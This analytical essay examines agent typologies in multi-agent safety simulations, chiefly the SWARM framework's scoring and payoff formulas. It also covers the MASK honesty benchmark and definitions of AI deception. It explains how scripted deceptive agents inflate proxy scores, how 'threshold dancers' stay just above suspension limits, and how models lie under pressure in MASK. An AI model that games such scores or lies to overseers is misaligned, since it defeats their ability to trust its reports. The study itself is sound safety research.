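# Sorting AI agents into honest, opportunistic, deceptive, adversarial and adaptive types, and why the sorting is difficult

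## What it means to give an agent a type

In research on multi-agent systems, an agent is a program that chooses actions and so affects others. Some agents are short scripts, and others use a large language model to make each decision. To study what happens when many agents trade, share work or compete, researchers often run a simulation. They write a small artificial world, put a population of agents into it, let the agents interact for a set number of rounds and measure the outcome. Before the first round, the researchers have to decide how each agent will behave. They usually do this by giving it a type, which is a label for the hidden features, such as an aim or a rule of conduct, that explain what it does. A typology is a fixed list of types into which every agent in a study falls, such as "honest, opportunistic, deceptive, adversarial, adaptive".

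All five labels appear in SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems), a simulation framework that Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) built and describe in the preprint *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*. A run lasts 20 epochs of 15 steps. At each step, one agent proposes an interaction to another, which accepts or rejects it. Every interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody can see which directly. An outside party can record only the observables, which are how far the task got, how often the work had to be redone, how often a checking program rejected it, whether anyone misused a tool, and whether the partner stayed engaged. SWARM combines these into an estimated probability that the interaction was beneficial. The baseline population has three honest agents, one opportunistic and one deceptive. A harsher "red team" population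 has four honest agents, two adversarial and two adaptive.

Between them, the preprint's appendix and the SWARM package page describe the five types roughly as follows:

- An honest agent cooperates on the basis of trust and works to complete its tasks.
- An opportunistic agent takes whatever pays most right now, cherry-picks tasks and ignores harm to others.
- A deceptive agent looks better than it is, either by inflating its scores without producing real value (the preprint) or by earning trust through honest behaviour and then exploiting the partners who trust it (the package).
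- An adversarial agent tries to do the system as much harm as it can, targeting honest agents and coordinating with allies.
- An adaptive agent, "adaptive adversarial" in the preprint, is an adversarial agent that behaves well for a moment after the system has suspended it and then goes back to exploitation.

The two accounts of "deceptive" describe different programs. One agent fakes its scores from the first step and is never honest, while the other builds trust first and does real good for a while. The package's code directory lists adaptive agents, but its table of agent policies omits them. The preprint also lists types beyond these five, including cautious agents that deal only with partners who have spotless records, reciprocators that copy a partner's last action, and "threshold dancers" that keep their scores just good enough to avoid suspension.

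A type is usually much coarser than a strategy. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) defines a strategy as a rule for what to do in any situation that might arise, where the situation includes the whole history of play so far. He studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore earns more points by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each end up with fewer points than two cooperators.

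If the game is repeated for three rounds, a strategy that involves no chance and looks only at the opponent's past moves has to fix one opening move, two replies for the second round and four for the third. Those seven choices allow 2 to the power 7, or 128, different strategies. For ten rounds the count is 2 to the power 1,023, a number with 308 digits, which is far too many to simulate. A typology names a handful of these strategies, or a handful of regions in the space of strategies.

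### Where the idea comes from

The word "type" in this sense goes back to a game theory paper, Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*. In one of its examples, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, but also on what it thinks the second believes about *its* costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi stopped this regress by putting everything private about player *i* (payoffs, resources, beliefs about the others) into an attribute vector *c*ᵢ, and calling each possible value of that vector a type. Chance then draws the players from populations of mixed types, following a joint probability distribution *R*\*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) that all of them know. Each player learns only its own type, and from this and *R*\* it can calculate how likely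 each combination of the others' types is.

In this scheme a player of a given type still has to choose what to do, and a full plan of play assigns a strategy to every type the player might turn out to have. Later work in artificial intelligence often uses the word in a stronger sense. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2018), describes a type as a complete specification of behaviour, which takes the observed history and returns a probability for each available action. SWARM's scripted agents are closer to this second usage, since the label settles how the agent will act.

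Harsanyi's distribution *R*\* also has a counterpart in simulations, the population table, which the researcher fills in by hand. No such table exists outside the simulation. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge as a limitation that every scenario uses fully observable types from a fixed taxonomy, while real deployments contain unknown types and behaviours nobody has seen before.

Axelrod classified agents by their behavior. He invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, received fourteen, added one that chose at random, and paired every program with every other and with a copy of itself for 200 moves. TIT FOR TAT, the winner, cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. JOSS does almost the same but defects 10 percent of the time after the opponent has cooperated. FRIEDMAN cooperates until the opponent defects once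 and then defects for the rest of the game. (The Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists this program, first named after its author, as "Grudger", which describes its behavior.) Axelrod also sorted the entries into classes, the most useful of which was "nice". A nice program is never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few moves. The eight best entries were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points a game, while the best of the others averaged 401. An observer can apply the label without knowing a program's purpose, and Axelrod states that players need not be rational or even make conscious choices.

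Engineers of distributed systems had a more practical reason for wanting types. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) set out to build a backup service in which private machines, or nodes, store one another's files without a central authority. Older theory divided nodes into correct and faulty and gave guarantees as long as the faulty ones stayed below a fixed share. Those guarantees fail when every owner has a motive to cheat a little, because all the nodes may then count as faulty. Aiyer and colleagues therefore used three classes, Byzantine, altruistic and rational, which give BAR its name. Altruistic nodes follow the agreed protocol exactly, even when they would gain by departing from it. Rational nodes depart from it if and only if doing so raises their net benefit. Byzantine nodes may depart from it in any way and for any reason. Someone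 may have misconfigured or hijacked them, or they may be pursuing a goal the designer does not know about, such as causing harm. Nodes that collude also count as Byzantine, as does any other node that fits neither of the other two classes.

Aiyer and colleagues argue that a protocol's designer needs a proof that holds whatever the nodes do. Testing the protocol against the attacks its designer thought of is not enough, they say, because nodes can develop arbitrarily subtle tactics. The same limit applies to simulations with scripted attackers, which can be informative only about the attacks somebody thought to script.

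### What researchers use types for

The simplest use of types is to set up a population of agents. A researcher who has scripted a few types can change the mix from three honest agents out of five to four out of eight, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the system still works.

Albrecht and Stone survey the use of types for prediction. An observer starts with a probability for each type on a list, watches what the agent does, and raises the probability of the types most likely to act that way. Suppose an unknown program is equally likely to be TIT FOR TAT or JOSS, and it cooperates in response to ten cooperative moves. TIT FOR TAT would always do this, but JOSS would do it with probability 0.9 to the power 10, or about 0.35, so the probability that the program is JOSS falls from one half to about 0.26. One unprovoked defection would then raise it to 1, because TIT FOR TAT never defects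 unprovoked. The method is fast and needs very little data, but it works only if the right type, or a similar one, is on the list. If the program is actually one that cooperates ten times and then defects forever, the observer wrongly becomes certain at the first defection that it is JOSS. Albrecht and Stone identify this as a weakness of the method, since the probabilities are relative to the listed types and don't account for the possibility that the right type is missing.

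An agent's type also affects whether punishing it will change its behavior. In the BAR design, penalties are meant for rational nodes. If a node answers late, the others can refuse it service or impose extra work, called penance, and a node that cares about its net benefit will learn to answer on time. A broken node will not, and a node that values harm may accept the penalty. To handle such Byzantine nodes, the design instead assumes that they make up at most (*n* − 2)/3 of the *n* nodes, which means at most nine of the 30 co-workers in one of its intended settings.

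### Aims, conduct and results

These typologies variously sort agents by their aims, the rules they follow, or the results of their actions. Harsanyi's types include payoffs, which express aims as numbers. Axelrod's term "nice" describes a program's conduct. He also defined a class by results, the "kingmakers", two programs that scored poorly but largely decided the ranking among the leaders. SWARM's circuit breaker sorts by results too. It suspends an agent once its recent record looks too harmful, whatever the cause.

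DOWNING, one of the kingmakers, shows how much an agent's conduct can differ from what its aim suggests. It estimates how the opponent responds to cooperation and to defection, then makes the choice with the best expected long-run score. That aim is not hostile. But DOWNING began each game by assuming that the opponent would not respond to its choices at all, which made it defect on the first two moves, so it was not nice. It finished tenth. According to Axelrod, the same program with a more optimistic starting assumption would have won by a large margin. Sorting by aims would put both versions in one class, even though they would treat their opponents quite differently.

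The five-type list mixes the principles. "Adversarial" describes an aim, to do harm. "Deceptive" describes a means, which an agent could use for profit or for sabotage. "Adaptive" describes a way of responding to what the system does, which is compatible with nearly any aim (an honest agent that learns from its rejections adapts too). "Opportunistic" mostly describes an aim, and "honest" is somewhere between an aim and a code of conduct. The BAR classes are also mixed, since altruistic nodes are defined by what they do and rational ones by what they want. Mixing principles is not in itself a mistake, but it means that some labels describe different things about an agent and can apply together.

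### Four demands on a typology

If the labels are to be used to set up populations, predict conduct and direct sanctions, every agent should fit exactly one type, and that type should stay stable over time and be recognisable from what can be observed.

Exclusion means that no agent belongs to more than one type. But a program that patiently earns the trust of honest agents in order to wreck the system they work in matches the package's descriptions of both a deceptive agent and an adversarial one.

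A set of types has coverage if every agent fits one of them. Suppose an agent pursues its task in good faith but gets most of the answers wrong because of a configuration error. BAR classes it as a Byzantine node. The five-type list has no clear place for it, because it has the aim of an honest agent but results similar to those of an adversarial one.

Stability requires an agent to keep its type for as long as anyone relies on the label. Aiersilan and Savitt report a companion simulation of an agent that kept optimising itself over 20 epochs and 579 interactions. It went through phases they call Farming, Drifting and Degraded, and cut its costs by 98 percent while still passing every pass-or-fail test. It could be classed as deceptive throughout, or as an honest agent that turned opportunistic around the middle.

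To recognize an agent's type, an observer must be able to infer it from the record of the agent's behavior. In the strictest version of the BAR design, following the protocol exactly is in every rational node's best interest, so rational nodes follow it just as altruistic ones do. Their messages look the same while the incentives hold, and even an observer with a complete log of the traffic could not tell which nodes would still follow the protocol if cheating became advantageous.

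## How the quality of an interaction is scored, and what each type scores

SWARM writes the hidden true value of an interaction as *v*, which is +1 for a beneficial interaction and −1 for a harmful one. Its estimate of *v* determines what the agents earn and how dangerous the population looks. The estimate ranks one pair of types in the wrong order, so everything calculated from it does too.

### From observables to a probability

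Aiersilan and Savitt turn the observables into four signals, each of which runs from about −1 (bad) to 1 (good):

- Task progress measures how far the task got.
- The rework signal equals 2 × 0.3ⁿ − 1, where *n* is the number of times the agents had to redo the work. With no rework it is 1. One round brings it down to −0.4 and a second to −0.82, after which further rounds hardly matter.
- The verifier signal is the average of two terms of the same form, one for rejections by a checking program (with 0.4 in place of 0.3) and one for flags of tool misuse (with 0.5). A clean record gives 1, a single rejection 0.4 and a single misuse flag 0.5.
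- Engagement measures the change in how engaged the partner is, with 0 as neutral.

A weighted sum of the four gives the proxy score, written *v̂*:

*v̂* = 0.4 × progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × verifier + 0.2 × engagement

Aiersilan and Savitt give progress double weight because it is the only signal that measures an outcome directly, and because they don't want one noisy penalty to overwhelm a productive interaction. They weight the other three signals equally because they had no data to justify preferring one.

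The weights add up to 1, so *v̂* also lies between −1 and 1. The last step converts it into the soft label *p*, the estimated probability that the interaction was beneficial:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*v̂*))

This is the S-shaped sigmoid function. A score of 0 gives *p* = 0.5, the best possible score gives 0.881 and the worst gives 0.119. The 2 in the exponent is a setting called *k*. A larger *k* pushes labels away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1.

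This formula counts the absence of problems as evidence of benefit. Suppose an agent makes no progress, its partner's engagement doesn't change, and nobody asks for rework or rejects anything. The absence of rework requests and the absence of rejections each contribute 0.2, so *v̂* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.69. The interaction is scored as probably beneficial partly because *v* has only two values, neither of which describes an interaction that was merely useless.

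### What each type scores

The preprint's appendix describes how each type generates its signals. Some entries are statistical distributions and others are only words:

| Type | Task progress | Rework | Verifier rejections | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Normal, mean 0.8, spread 0.1 | Near 0 | Near 0 | No value given |
| Opportunistic | Normal, mean 0.4, spread 0.4 | Poisson, mean 1 | No value given | No value given |
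| Deceptive | About 0 | Artificially low | No value given | High |
| Adversarial | Below 0 | No value given | High | No value given |
| Adaptive adversarial | As adversarial, but briefly above 0 after a suspension | As adversarial | As adversarial | No value given |

For cautious agents and reciprocators, the appendix gives rules about whom to deal with but no signal values. "Deceptive" here has the preprint's meaning. A deceptive agent as the package defines it would score like an honest agent while it was still earning trust, because its interactions would be just as good during that time.

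The honest, opportunistic and deceptive entries are specific enough to put through the formula at their mean values. The calculation assumes that no agent incurs verifier rejections or misuse flags, that honest and opportunistic agents get neutral engagement, and that "high" engagement for the deceptive agent means the maximum of 1. The opportunistic agent's rework follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives no rework about 37 percent of the time, one round another 37 percent, and more the rest of the time. Averaged over this distribution, its rework signal is almost exactly 0.

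| Type | From progress | From rework | From verifier | From engagement | Score *v̂* | Soft label *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Opportunistic | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Deceptive | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The agent that creates no value scores higher than the one that creates some, because it gets the maximum score on the three indirect signals, which together make up 60 percent of the weight.

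The result does not depend much on the assumptions. If the opportunistic agent also had full engagement, its label would rise only to 0.75. If the deceptive agent had neutral engagement, it would still get 0.69. A stricter checking program would not put the two in the right order by itself either. Rejections affect only half of the verifier signal, so without misuse flags, no number of rejections can push that signal below 0. Even if the checker kept rejecting a deceptive agent's work indefinitely, the agent would have a score of 0.4 and a label of 0.69, and would still rank above an opportunistic agent with no rejections.

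Honest agents also score only slightly above the deceptive one. A single round of rework lowers the score by 0.28, as much as a loss of 0.7 in task progress. An honest agent that makes its usual progress but has to redo the work once drops to *p* = 0.71, below the deceptive agent's 0.77. Caution can lower the score too. In a companion experiment with Claude models, Aiersilan and Savitt found that agents with explicit safety prompts came out marginally *more* toxic than others, because the scoring program rated their cautious monitoring language as less cooperative.

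### Payoffs and harm to others

SWARM never pays agents according to *v*. It pays them the amount they would earn on average if *p* were the true probability of benefit. The expected surplus of an interaction is

*S* = *p* × *s*⁺ − (1 − *p*) × *s*⁻

where *s*⁺ is the gain from a beneficial interaction and *s*⁻ the loss from a harmful one. A harmful interaction also does damage of size *h* to the wider system. The expected value of this damage is the externality, meaning harm that falls on others than those who took part:

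*E* = (1 − *p*) × *h*

The agent that proposed the interaction then receives

*π* = *θS* − *τ* − *c* − *ρE* + *wr*

Here *θ* is the agent's share of the surplus (one half in every scenario), *τ* is any payment it makes to its partner, and *c* covers taxes, audit penalties and other costs of governance. The setting *ρ* determines how much of the externality the agent bears, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The last term rewards reputation *r* with weight *w*. The partner's payoff has the same form, except that the partner gets the remaining share of the surplus and receives *τ* instead of paying it.

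In the baseline scenario *s*⁺ is 2, *s*⁻ is 1 and *h* is 2. (The red-team scenario raises them to 3, 1.5 and 2.5.) With the baseline numbers, and leaving out transfers, governance costs and reputation, the three types earn the following per interaction:

| Type | Surplus *S* | Externality *E* | Payoff if *ρ* = 0 | Payoff if *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.43 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Opportunistic | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.51 | −0.15 |
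| Deceptive | 1.31 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

Charging agents for the harm they cause is a standard remedy in economics, and *ρ* is meant to apply it, but the charge depends on estimated harm. At *ρ* = 1 an agent breaks even when *p* is about 0.71. The opportunistic agent falls below this and has a negative payoff on every interaction, even though it gets some of the work done, while the deceptive agent is above it and still has a positive payoff. The formula also credits the deceptive agent with a surplus of 1.31 although it produces nothing, so any total of these payoffs will include value that nobody received. SWARM's own project page attributes one surprising result on population mix to the way SWARM prices the externality.

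### Toxicity and the quality gap

Toxicity, SWARM's main measure of danger, is the average of 1 − *p* over accepted interactions. At the mean values above, honest agents contribute 0.19 per interaction, opportunistic agents 0.33 and deceptive agents 0.23.

In the baseline population of three honest agents, one opportunistic and one deceptive, toxicity is about 0.23 if each agent accounts for the same number of accepted interactions. Replacing the opportunistic agent with a second deceptive one lowers toxicity to 0.21. The population looks safer despite more deception and less real work, because SWARM computes toxicity from the same proxy that deceptive agents inflate. Replacing an honest agent with a deceptive one does raise toxicity, but only slightly, since the two types differ by just 0.04 per interaction.

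The developers describe toxicity above 0.3 as a sign of "serious problems", and the sample configuration in the SWARM usage instructions sets 0.3 as the highest acceptable value. A population of only deceptive agents would pass with a toxicity of 0.23, while a population of only opportunistic agents would fail with 0.33.

The quality gap measures how well agents choose which proposals to accept. It is the average *p* of accepted interactions minus the average *p* of rejected ones. A negative gap indicates adverse selection, the economic term for people in a market accepting the worse offers because they cannot judge quality. But if agents accept every proposal from the deceptive agent and reject every one from the opportunistic agent, the gap is 0.77 − 0.67, or +0.10, and they seem to be choosing well.

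Two other measures in the preprint depend on *p*. "Conditional loss" compares the proposer's average payoff in accepted interactions with its average in all interactions. "Spread" multiplies *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ by the difference between the average *p* of accepted interactions and the average *p* of all interactions. If some proposals are accepted and some rejected, spread always has the same sign as the quality gap, so it cannot reveal a mistake that the quality gap does not show.

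The SWARM package also measures an "illusion delta". This is the average *p* of accepted interactions, which measures how good the system looks, minus a measure of how consistently the agents decide when the same situation is replayed. A large positive value means that the system looks better than it is, so the measure can expose agents that are fluent but erratic. However, a deceptive agent that follows a fixed script may make the same decision in every replay. Its consistency is then 1 and its illusion delta is 0.77 − 1 = −0.23, which the package would class as genuinely stable.

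### The case for soft labels

Aiersilan and Savitt's main argument for using probabilities is that a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", though easier to act on, throws away information. If an evaluation gives an interaction a 60 percent chance of being beneficial and the system records it as safe, the record omits the 40 percent chance of harm. This may not matter much for one interaction, but it matters more over many. If *p* is the probability that an interaction is beneficial, a cutoff at 0.5 passes 1,000 interactions with *p* = 0.6 and another 1,000 with *p* = 0.95, although the first group should contain about 400 harmful interactions and the second about 50.

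They also argue from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for the measure. A pass mark gives agents a precise target, and an agent that clears it has no reason to do better. SWARM's "threshold dancers" are scripted to behave this way. They also cite the self-optimising agent, which passed every pass-or-fail test even though its decline showed in four soft measures: the trend in toxicity, the quality gap, the variance in quality and the shift in the distribution of quality.

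The first argument is right that a probability can be turned into a verdict later but can't be recovered from one. This shows only that a soft label is better than a hard label made from the same score. If the score is wrong, both labels will be wrong. A yes-or-no system with a cutoff at 0.5 would pass the deceptive agent, and its soft label is also high, at 0.77. The self-optimising agent was a more favourable case because its observables must have got worse for the soft measures to detect anything, whereas the deceptive type aims to keep most of its observables looking good.

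Goodhart's law applies to *p* as well. An agent can get a better label by raising the engagement signal from 0 to 1, which counts as much as an extra 0.5 of task progress and may be much easier. SWARM also has to go back to yes-or-no decisions whenever it acts, such as whether its circuit breaker should suspend an agent.

### An uncalibrated probability

In the preprint, Aiersilan and Savitt introduce the soft label as the output of a "calibrated proxy", and the package page also describes the sigmoid as calibrated. But in the preprint's list of limitations, they call the mapping uncalibrated and a stark simplification, and say a real application would need rigorous calibration against a dense set of human judgements.

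A classifier is perfectly calibrated if predictions made with confidence *p* are correct a fraction *p* of the time. If SWARM were perfectly calibrated, 80 percent of interactions labelled 0.8 would be beneficial. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) takes this definition from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, which Aiersilan and Savitt also cite for their sigmoid. The 2017 paper recommends temperature scaling, which adjusts one number, the temperature, to make a network's stated confidence more accurate. SWARM's *k* acts as an inverse temperature.

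In temperature scaling, researchers use examples with known labels to choose the temperature that minimises the network's cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes a variant that picks the temperature at which average confidence equals the share of correct predictions. Both methods need ground truth, whereas SWARM simply sets *k* to 2. The derivation of its payoffs then takes *v* to be +1 with probability *p*, which assumes that *p* is calibrated, although SWARM has not calibrated it.

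The choice of *k* has a large effect on toxicity. For a population of honest agents that all behave at their mean values, toxicity is 0.33 at *k* = 1, 0.19 at *k* = 2 and 0.05 at *k* = 4. The agents behave the same way in all three cases, yet at *k* = 1 they would be above the developers' threshold for serious problems. A toxicity of 0.19 should therefore not be read to mean that 19 percent of honest interactions do harm. Comparisons between two runs with the same settings are more reliable than any single value, provided that the proxy errs equally in both.

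Fitting *k* to human judgements would calibrate the scale but not change the ranking. For any positive *k*, a higher score gives a higher label, so the deceptive agent at 0.60 still ranks above the opportunistic one at 0.36. Changing the order would require different weights or a new observable that deceptive agents find hard to fake, such as an independent inspection of the finished work.

Even a well-fitted label can become inaccurate when the mix of agent types changes. Suppose that, among interactions labelled 0.77, four fifths come from honest agents and are beneficial 96 percent of the time, while one fifth come from deceptive agents and are never beneficial. About 77 percent are then beneficial, so the label is calibrated. If the deceptive share rises to one half, only 48 percent are beneficial, but the label stays at 0.77 because the observables look the same. An observer who could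 see that the mix had changed would already know much of what the label was supposed to reveal.

### Figures that do not fit the formula

In a robustness check, also in the appendix, Aiersilan and Savitt vary the weights and report the average *p* of honest and adversarial agents. Adversarial agents average 0.150 with equal weights, 0.098 with the default weights, and 0.034 with 80 percent of the weight on task progress.

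The last two figures are impossible under the stated formula. Each of the three sets of weights adds up to 1, so the score cannot go below −1, and with *k* = 2 the label cannot go below 0.119. An average of 0.098 would need a score of about −1.11, and 0.034 would need about −1.67. Even an agent with the worst possible progress, endless rework and endless rejections would have a label of 0.23 if its engagement were neutral and it had no misuse flags.

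A larger *k* in that one check would not explain the figures either. *k* would have to be at least 3.35 to reach 0.034, and the honest agents' label under the default weights would then be about 0.92 at mean values, but the preprint reports 0.742. Its other figures for honest agents don't match the formula any better. They rise from 0.681 with equal weights to 0.865 with the heavy weight on progress, while the formula gives between 0.80 and 0.81 throughout. Full engagement would raise the formula's result with the heavy weight on progress only to 0.84.

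The preprint's reported toxicity of 0.300 for its baseline scenario is also higher than the appendix's mean values would suggest. If the agents had equal shares of accepted interactions, toxicity should be about 0.23. For it to reach 0.300, the one opportunistic agent would have to account for nearly four fifths of those interactions. Rejections and misuse flags that the appendix does not list could also explain the difference, and the program may well use different settings from the published ones. Until someone runs the code and compares the results, the formula and the reported figures are best treated as two separate descriptions of SWARM.

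From their check, Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that changing the weights narrows or widens the margins between interactions without upsetting their overall ranking. But the check covers only honest and adversarial agents, the easiest pair to separate. Running the same three sets of weights through the formula for the other types, with the same assumptions as before, gives a different picture:

| Weights (progress, rework, verifier, engagement) | Honest | Opportunistic | Deceptive |
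|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The deceptive agent scores higher than the honest and opportunistic agents when all signals have equal weight, and lower than both when progress is weighted heavily. If the other signals share the remaining weight equally, the honest agent overtakes the deceptive one once progress has more than about 29 percent of the total weight, and the opportunistic agent does so above about 63 percent. At the default of 40 percent, only the honest agent would then score higher than the deceptive one.

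## Honest and deceptive agents

In SWARM, honest agents are those that cooperate and complete tasks. Neither the preprint by Aiersilan and Savitt nor the SWARM package page mentions telling the truth when describing them. People use "honest" to mean at least three things: saying what one believes, doing a task properly, and cooperating with others.

An agent can tell the truth, complete its task or cooperate with others without doing all three. A coding agent may fail at a task and report the failure accurately. Another may finish the task and then invent a test result to make its report look better. A player in the prisoner's dilemma who announces a defection and then defects is truthful but uncooperative, while members of a price-fixing ring can cooperate with one another and lie to their customers.

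SWARM mostly scores whether an agent does its task properly. None of its four signals directly records whether the agent's statements were true, so an agent that admits a failure gets no credit for admitting it. Failing or shirking a task is different from deceiving someone, so SWARM's "honest" and "deceptive" are not two ends of one scale. An agent could do excellent work while lying about how it did it.

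### Honesty and accuracy

Tests of language models have often confused honesty with accuracy. A model that knows more will do better on a factual quiz even if it is just as willing to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure the two separately. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept the statement as true. Inaccuracy is holding a false belief.

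MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each uses a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 percent). A human-written "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something else. It may ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or give it facts in private and encourage it to tell the user something different. Separate neutral questions establish what the model believes. Ren and colleagues count an answer as a belief only if the model gives it three times in a row and, for yes-or-no propositions, also answers two related questions consistently. They skip this step if the facts are in the prompt itself.

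A second language model then reads each response and records the answer it gives to the proposition, and a program compares the answers. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time.

The table gives some of the results in percent. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | States its belief | Lies | Evades or has no belief | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers | Accuracy |
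|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 36 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 67 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 82 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 56 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 49 | 23.0 |

Ren and colleagues write that no model was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases, but their full results give 47.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o had correct beliefs on more than three quarters of the examples and still lied on 44.5 percent of them. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63 percent of the examples, so a single run misses some lies.

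Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). In a post on the forum LessWrong, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers put less weight on the honesty result because other versions of the score gave weaker correlations. They are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

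The honesty score is 100 percent minus the share of lies. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that this rewards models for evading the question or having no clear beliefs. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has the best score in the full results, 86.9, but it lied about half the time when it had a belief and gave a clear answer. The researchers replied that they had also tried leaving out the examples without a belief. The correlation between honesty and computing power was still negative, but weaker.

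Some later models score much higher. Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) scored 95.33 in September 2025 on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, compared with 72.27 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 53.00 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. The top score on a later version, Scale Labs' *MASK*, is 96.28. The best models therefore lie far less under this kind of pressure than the 2025 paper might suggest. However, Scale AI reports that models evade or lack a belief in roughly 25 to 35 percent of cases. If that range holds for Claude Sonnet 4, it said what it believed in only 60 to 70 percent of cases.

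### A definition of deception

Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. This definition includes deceiving someone through actions alone, which is not lying, and excludes lies that nobody believes.

Requiring that the belief actually be *caused* is a drawback if the aim is to classify agents, because a failed attempt at deception is as much evidence about an agent as a successful one. MASK never checks whether anyone was deceived, which seems better for this purpose.

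The target must also end up with a false belief, but beliefs come in degrees. Suppose a seller's claim raises a buyer's confidence in something false from 10 to 40 percent. The buyer still thinks it is probably false, but may now take a gamble that loses money. Whether this counts as deception depends on a cutoff for confidence, which the one-sentence definition does not include.

The deceiver must not share the belief. This condition excludes honest mistakes, but it does not require the deceiver to believe the opposite. A model that makes up a statistic on a question where it has no view meets the condition, whereas MASK records "no belief" and does not count the statistic as a lie. I think most readers of the statistic would agree with the definition rather than MASK.

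All this assumes that a language model can have beliefs, which many people doubt. Ren and colleagues accept that a model without beliefs cannot lie in the standard sense. They cite research on models' internal workings, such as a network trained on the board game Othello that represents the board internally, and evidence that a model that has learned where the Eiffel Tower is uses that fact across different prompts. In their own tests, larger models gave consistent answers more often. This supports a modest notion of belief, a stable tendency to answer and act as if something were true. Identifying beliefs this way also assumes that the model answers sincerely when nobody is pressing it. A model that gave the same false answer each time it was asked a question neutrally would be classed as honest but inaccurate.

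Intention is harder still. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) summarises an approach that looks only at behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the agent would be content with the other policy were the outcome guaranteed either way, then it intended the outcome.

The example is a game between a defender, *S*, and a possible attacker, *T*. Only *S* knows whether it is strong or weak. *S* defends or retreats, and *T* then decides whether to attack. Since *S* is rarely weak, its best policy is always to defend, and *T*'s best policy is to attack only if *S* retreats. An honest *S* would defend when strong and retreat when weak, and *S* would choose this policy if *T* were certain not to attack. So a weak *S* defends to prevent an attack. It also defends to make *T* believe, falsely, that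 it is strong, since it would have no need to bluff if *T* were going to believe this whatever *S* did.

The test avoids any claim about inner experience, but it depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that did not occur. A researcher with a simulation can find this out by rerunning the game with *T*'s policy fixed, but a log of one game is not enough. The test is also lenient. A simple program that learns to set prices could pass it, and some people will not want to call that intention.

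In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) set aside the question of beliefs and goals. They ask whether a system regularly behaves in ways that tend to create false beliefs in users, and focus on cases where it does so because it is optimising for something other than truth. They argue that what matters for reducing risk is whether the behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. This test is easier to apply, but it groups fixed bad habits with flexible plans, even though the two call for different responses. Blocking one false phrase may be enough to stop a habit, but an agent whose goal is to create a false belief can look for another way to do so.

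### The two deceptive agents in SWARM

The preprint's deceptive agent fakes its score from the start by manipulating a formula, which has no beliefs and so cannot be deceived. But a researcher who reads the score, or a partner who relies on it, can come to believe that the work was useful. It is doubtful that the agent intends this. Its script runs the same way whatever anyone believes, so it would do the same if a high score were guaranteed. By the behavioural test, the intention to mislead belongs to the programmer.

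The package's agent does real work while it earns trust, so its partners are right to think that each job went well. But they falsely believe that the good conduct will continue.

If an agent behaves well at first and later exploits its partners, when the deception began depends on why it behaved well. If it would have exploited them immediately had their trust been guaranteed, then it behaved well to win that trust and was deceiving them from the start, even while they benefited. Another agent might work well for the sake of the work and notice only later that it could exploit its partners. That agent betrays them but did not deceive them at the start, though its record could be identical to the first agent's.

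The distinction affects what an inspector could find. An inspector who checked the finished work would catch the preprint's agent on its first job, if they could see that the job had made no progress. The same check would not catch the package's agent during the first phase, because there is nothing wrong with its work in that phase.

### Hard cases

An honest mistake is fairly easy to classify. A model that repeats a false statement it believes is not deceiving, and MASK records it as inaccurate. On Park and colleagues' account, however, the model may still count as deceptive. If training on user approval has taught it to reassure people falsely, that pattern fits their description of deception, even if the model gives the same false answer to a neutral question.

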